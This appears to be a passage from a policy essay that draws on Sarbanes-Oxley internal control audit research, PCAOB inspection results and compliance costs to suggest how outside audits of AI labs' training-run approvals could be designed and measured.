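Other researchers chose their companies differently and mostly found fewer warnings. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, point out that Rice and Weber counted only first restatements where the company admitted a control weakness, and they drop both restrictions. Rice, Weber and Wu used a larger sample of restatements, according to Global Compliance News' *Study disclosing internal control weaknesses may backfire* (2015). GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a review for Congress of the Act's costs and effects, cites two more studies, Radu and Segalin Zanella (2023) on restatements and Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017) on fraud.

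| Study | Companies | Share with a weakness reported beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Radu and Segalin Zanella | 53 that restated, 2005–2018 | 34% |
| Rice and Weber | First restatements with an admitted control weakness, 2005–2009 | 32% |
| Donelson and colleagues | 127 fraud cases, 2005–2010 | 28% |
| Rice, Weber and Wu | 659 that restated, 2004–2010 | 20% |
| DeFond and Lennox | Clients of the four largest audit firms with misstated accounts | 4% in 2010, 9% in 2013 |

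Radu and Segalin Zanella also examined 53 companies with reliable accounts, and about 6% of those had received an adverse opinion on their controls. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 audited companies have accounts they will later restate. At these rates, auditors would give adverse opinions to about 10 of the 30 and about 55 of the other 970. Those 55 opinions aren't necessarily mistakes, since a control can be weak without letting an error through. About 16% of the companies with adverse opinions would later restate their accounts, compared with 3% of all the companies, so an adverse opinion is a useful warning. But about 2% of the companies with clean opinions would also restate, so a clean opinion is only weak evidence that the accounts are reliable. A clean report on a lab's approvals might be equally weak evidence, especially if the auditor relied on samples.

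### What auditors and inspectors add

Congress exempted smaller companies from the auditor's report on internal controls. In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies failed to disclose that their controls were ineffective. The researchers estimated that unrepaired controls reduced operating performance by $719 million, and that the missing disclosures delayed a $935 million fall in market value.

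Adding the two costs together would be a mistake, because a delayed fall in share prices mostly moves money from people who bought too early to people who sold in time, whereas poor performance is a loss for the company's owners as a group. The $719 million performance loss alone is nearly twice the savings, but it depends on an estimate of how the companies would have done with better controls, which nobody can observe.

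The auditor's report looks less valuable when judged by restatements. According to SEC data in GAO's review, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of the medium-sized companies that needed an auditor's report. Emerging growth companies, which are also exempt, had a higher rate of 4.0%, but they are generally younger. These rates are hard to interpret because auditors may find more errors, which would make audited companies restate more often.

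The evidence for inspecting the auditors is better. DeFond and Lennox collected 13,933 audit opinions on internal control for the financial years 2010 to 2013. For each audit firm, they calculated how often PCAOB inspectors had criticised its work on controls, then checked whether the firm issued more adverse opinions afterwards. They allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year. The predicted chance of an adverse opinion was 2.0% when inspectors had criticised 2.7% of the audits they examined, and 5.2% when they had criticised 38.5%.

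Companies with misstated accounts also received more adverse opinions, and audit fees rose, which suggests that auditors did extra work rather than issuing adverse opinions indiscriminately. Criticism of other parts of the audits had no such effect. The published version, Defond and Lennox (2017), also concludes that inspections made auditors test controls more thoroughly.

There is less evidence on IT controls, which are mainly what a lab would be copying. DeFond and Lennox found that criticism of auditors' IT tests had no statistically significant effect on later opinions, while criticism of their tests on particular accounts did. But inspectors had found inadequate IT tests in only 2.9% of audits, against 15.8% for particular accounts, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. *The Consequences of Information Technology Control Weaknesses on Management Information Systems* (Li,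 Peters and colleagues, 2012) found that companies with material weaknesses in IT controls made less accurate forecasts, particularly if the weakness affected data processing. This supports the view that bad IT controls lead to bad information, but it doesn't show that auditing the controls fixes them.

### The sudden improvement of 2025

PCAOB inspectors call an audit deficient if the firm didn't gather enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the internal controls or both. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) reports that 39% of the audits reviewed across all firms inspected in 2024 were deficient, down from 46% in 2023. That rate doesn't separate deficiencies in auditing the accounts from those in auditing internal controls, but the update lists the auditing of internal control among the areas with recurring deficiencies.

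In August 2026 the PCAOB published much better inspection results for the Big Four audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Their combined deficiency rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the same years. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were still at 34% and 33%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*.

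The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of a fall this large happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Earlier trends pointed to a rate of 14–17% in 2025. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The post suggests that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

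The rate has risen before when inspectors paid more attention. DeFond and Lennox found that inspectors criticized the Big Four's work on internal controls in 3.8% of inspected audits in 2010 and 32.7% in 2013, after the PCAOB told them to concentrate on it. Audits are very unlikely to have become that much worse in three years.

Even an accurate deficiency rate measures the quality of the audits, not the accounts. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement. The center represents audit firms, but its point is sound because badly audited accounts may still be correct.

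A body that inspected AI auditors should publish how it chose which audits to inspect and how many hours it spent on each. It could also repeat some checks every year. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether improved inspection results came from better audits or easier inspections.

### What companies pay

In the Act's early years, companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with section 404. Peter Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) uses this cut-off to compare small companies that had to comply with similar ones that didn't. Compliance led companies to report profits more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but it was expensive and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. The section 404 audits in this period followed the PCAOB's first standard for them. The PCAOB replaced that standard in 2007 after its inspectors found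 the audits inefficient and too costly.

GAO has more recent figures for 98 companies that lost their exemption from the auditor's report between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it, and generally levelled off after that. After adjusting for revenue, GAO found that fees were 19% higher without the exemption. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all companies, and that it couldn't separate the cost of auditing controls from the rest of the fee.

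Companies also pay their own staff to document and test controls. In a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, which GAO cites, companies with revenue above $10 billion spent an average of about $1.8 million a year on this, less than 0.02% of their revenue. A biotechnology company told GAO that losing the exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs. For a company with $20 million in revenue, that extra $900,000 would be 4.5% of revenue.

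A large AI lab could easily afford these sums. $1.8 million would pay for less than two days of chip use in the earlier example of a 43-day training run. Waiting for approvals could cost more than documenting them. A start-up with 30 staff would find the fixed costs much harder to bear, but it could reduce them by sharing an auditor with other small labs and auditing only its high-risk runs.

### Who will still need an audit

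On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed simpler filing categories and lighter requirements for most listed companies, as summarised in its *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026). The proposal would require an auditor's report on controls only from companies with at least $2 billion of publicly held shares and at least 60 months of reporting, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026). The others would still have to assess their own controls.

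Under the current rules, Anthropic's first auditor's report on internal control would probably cover 2027. If the SEC adopts the proposal unchanged, the 60-month wait means Anthropic probably wouldn't need one until its report for 2031, published in early 2032, however large the company becomes.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC that it shouldn't adopt the proposal in its current form. He argued that Congress gave emerging companies lighter rules as a temporary step towards full ones, and that the proposal would make the lighter rules the default for about 81% of companies. Umesh (2026) reports in *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* that audit firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees.

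Other safeguards are loosening as well:

- A New York Stock Exchange proposal would give newly listed companies up to five years to set up internal audit. Cohn (2026), in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal*, reports that the internal auditors' professional body opposes it.
- The PCAOB proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved an amended quality control standard on 2 November, to take effect on 15 December, as Bramwell (2026), in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB,'*, reports.
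- The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27% fewer than in 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

The SEC has a reasonable argument for exempting companies by size. The 80.8% of companies that would be exempt account for only 6.5% of the market's publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, so most of investors' money would still be in companies with audited controls. Shareholders also can't lose more than they invested.

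That argument doesn't work for AI models, because the harm a model can do isn't limited by the value of the company that trained it. A 40-person lab whose model is very good at hacking could cause as much damage as a far larger company. California's SB 53, which puts its main duties on developers with high revenue, has a similar weakness. Lawmakers deciding which labs need an audit would do better to look at the most dangerous model each lab has or could soon train.

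### What could replace restatements

Much of this research depends on restatements, which are public and numerous enough for comparing groups of companies. GAO cites a count of 888 for 2022 and 2023.

Restatements are an imperfect measure because many misstatements never come to light. Researchers count a company that hides its errors well as having reliable accounts. The number of restatements can also jump for reasons that have little to do with weaker controls. It peaked in 2021 mainly because of a boom in shell companies formed to buy other businesses. Many of these shell companies had to correct how they accounted for certain securities.

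AI approvals have no equivalent measure, and disasters are too rare to serve as one. Suppose each of six labs has a 5% chance per year of a dangerous unauthorised run, and good controls would halve that chance. Over ten years, the labs would have an average of three such runs in total without the controls and 1.5 with them. If two runs were discovered, nobody could tell whether the controls had worked.

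The closest match to a financial restatement would be a public correction of an approval. A lab would publish one if it learned that a run had no valid approval or had exceeded its limits, or that a test result in the change record was seriously wrong. Researchers could then check whether the auditor had reported a weakness beforehand, as Rice and Weber did for financial restatements. Anthropic did something similar when it raised an earlier risk assessment after finding an eleven-month gap in its safety classifiers.

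Corrections would make careful labs look worse, because a lab that searches hard for its mistakes will publish more of them. Each lab should therefore publish how many old records it rechecked as well as how many were wrong. A lab could also decide that an embarrassing mistake wasn't serious enough to publish, so the outside auditor should be able to require a correction.

Reviewing decisions with hindsight would produce more data. A year after each high-risk decision, outside experts could compare the approvers' forecasts with what testers and users have since learned about the model. If six labs each made 64 such decisions a year, as the invented lab does, the total would be 384. If 10% of them turned out to be seriously wrong, researchers would have about 38 failures a year to study. The experts would have to remember that a decision's outcome doesn't always show whether it was sensible.

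Unlike restatements, planted test requests let a lab count the faults its approvers missed, because it knows how many it planted. Four tests a year at each of six labs would give 120 results in five years. But the tests measure only whether approvers catch the kinds of fault that testers think of.

None of these would reliably reveal a run that executives had hidden by falsifying the records. An outside record of chip use would help, such as one kept by a cloud company that rents the chips to the lab.

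If labs adopt no outcome measure, they will probably judge their approvals by whatever is easy to count, such as completed forms or audits without findings. Neither managers who wanted to drop a check nor staff who wanted to keep it could prove whether it was useful. The rules would then tend to grow after a scandal and shrink when competition increased. Labs would also have little basis for choosing an auditor except price and reputation.

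### Paperwork and protection

Formal compliance could make a lab less safe if staff spent their time producing evidence for auditors instead of looking for problems. An audit committee member told GAO that auditors at one company spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which was out of proportion to the company's growth. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing demands. PCAOB officials said the standard had stayed the same since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

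Security certificates can also make a company seem safer than it is. The US retailer Target passed an assessment against the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. By the end of the year, hackers had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its systems.

Neither case proves that paperwork took the place of protection. Target might have lost the data sooner without the standard, and the extra audit hours may have uncovered real faults. DeFond and Lennox's results suggest that at least some of the extra work auditors do under pressure is useful.

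Defenders of the Act can also reply that records and penalties change people's behaviour even when audits miss things. Some evidence supports this for records. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* examines companies worth less than $150 million. When the smallest ones first had to assess their own controls, with no auditor's report, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell significantly more than that of slightly larger companies. Having to write an assessment seems to have led some managers to fix the problems they found. An AI lab could get some of this benefit before anyone agrees on standards for outside auditors.

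The evidence on penalties is less encouraging. Among the 659 restating companies that Rice, Weber and Wu studied, those that had reported weaknesses to investors beforehand were more likely to face penalties in court or from regulators than those that hadn't. This held even where there was evidence of intentional misstatement, according to the American Accounting Association. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it.

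A lab's directors can avoid creating the same incentive. Suppose an engineer reports that a maintenance command lets people start training runs without approval. The engineer shouldn't lose a bonus for having used the command, and the team should get time to fix it. The directors should save the serious penalties for a manager who knew about the command and still signed a statement that every run had its approvals.
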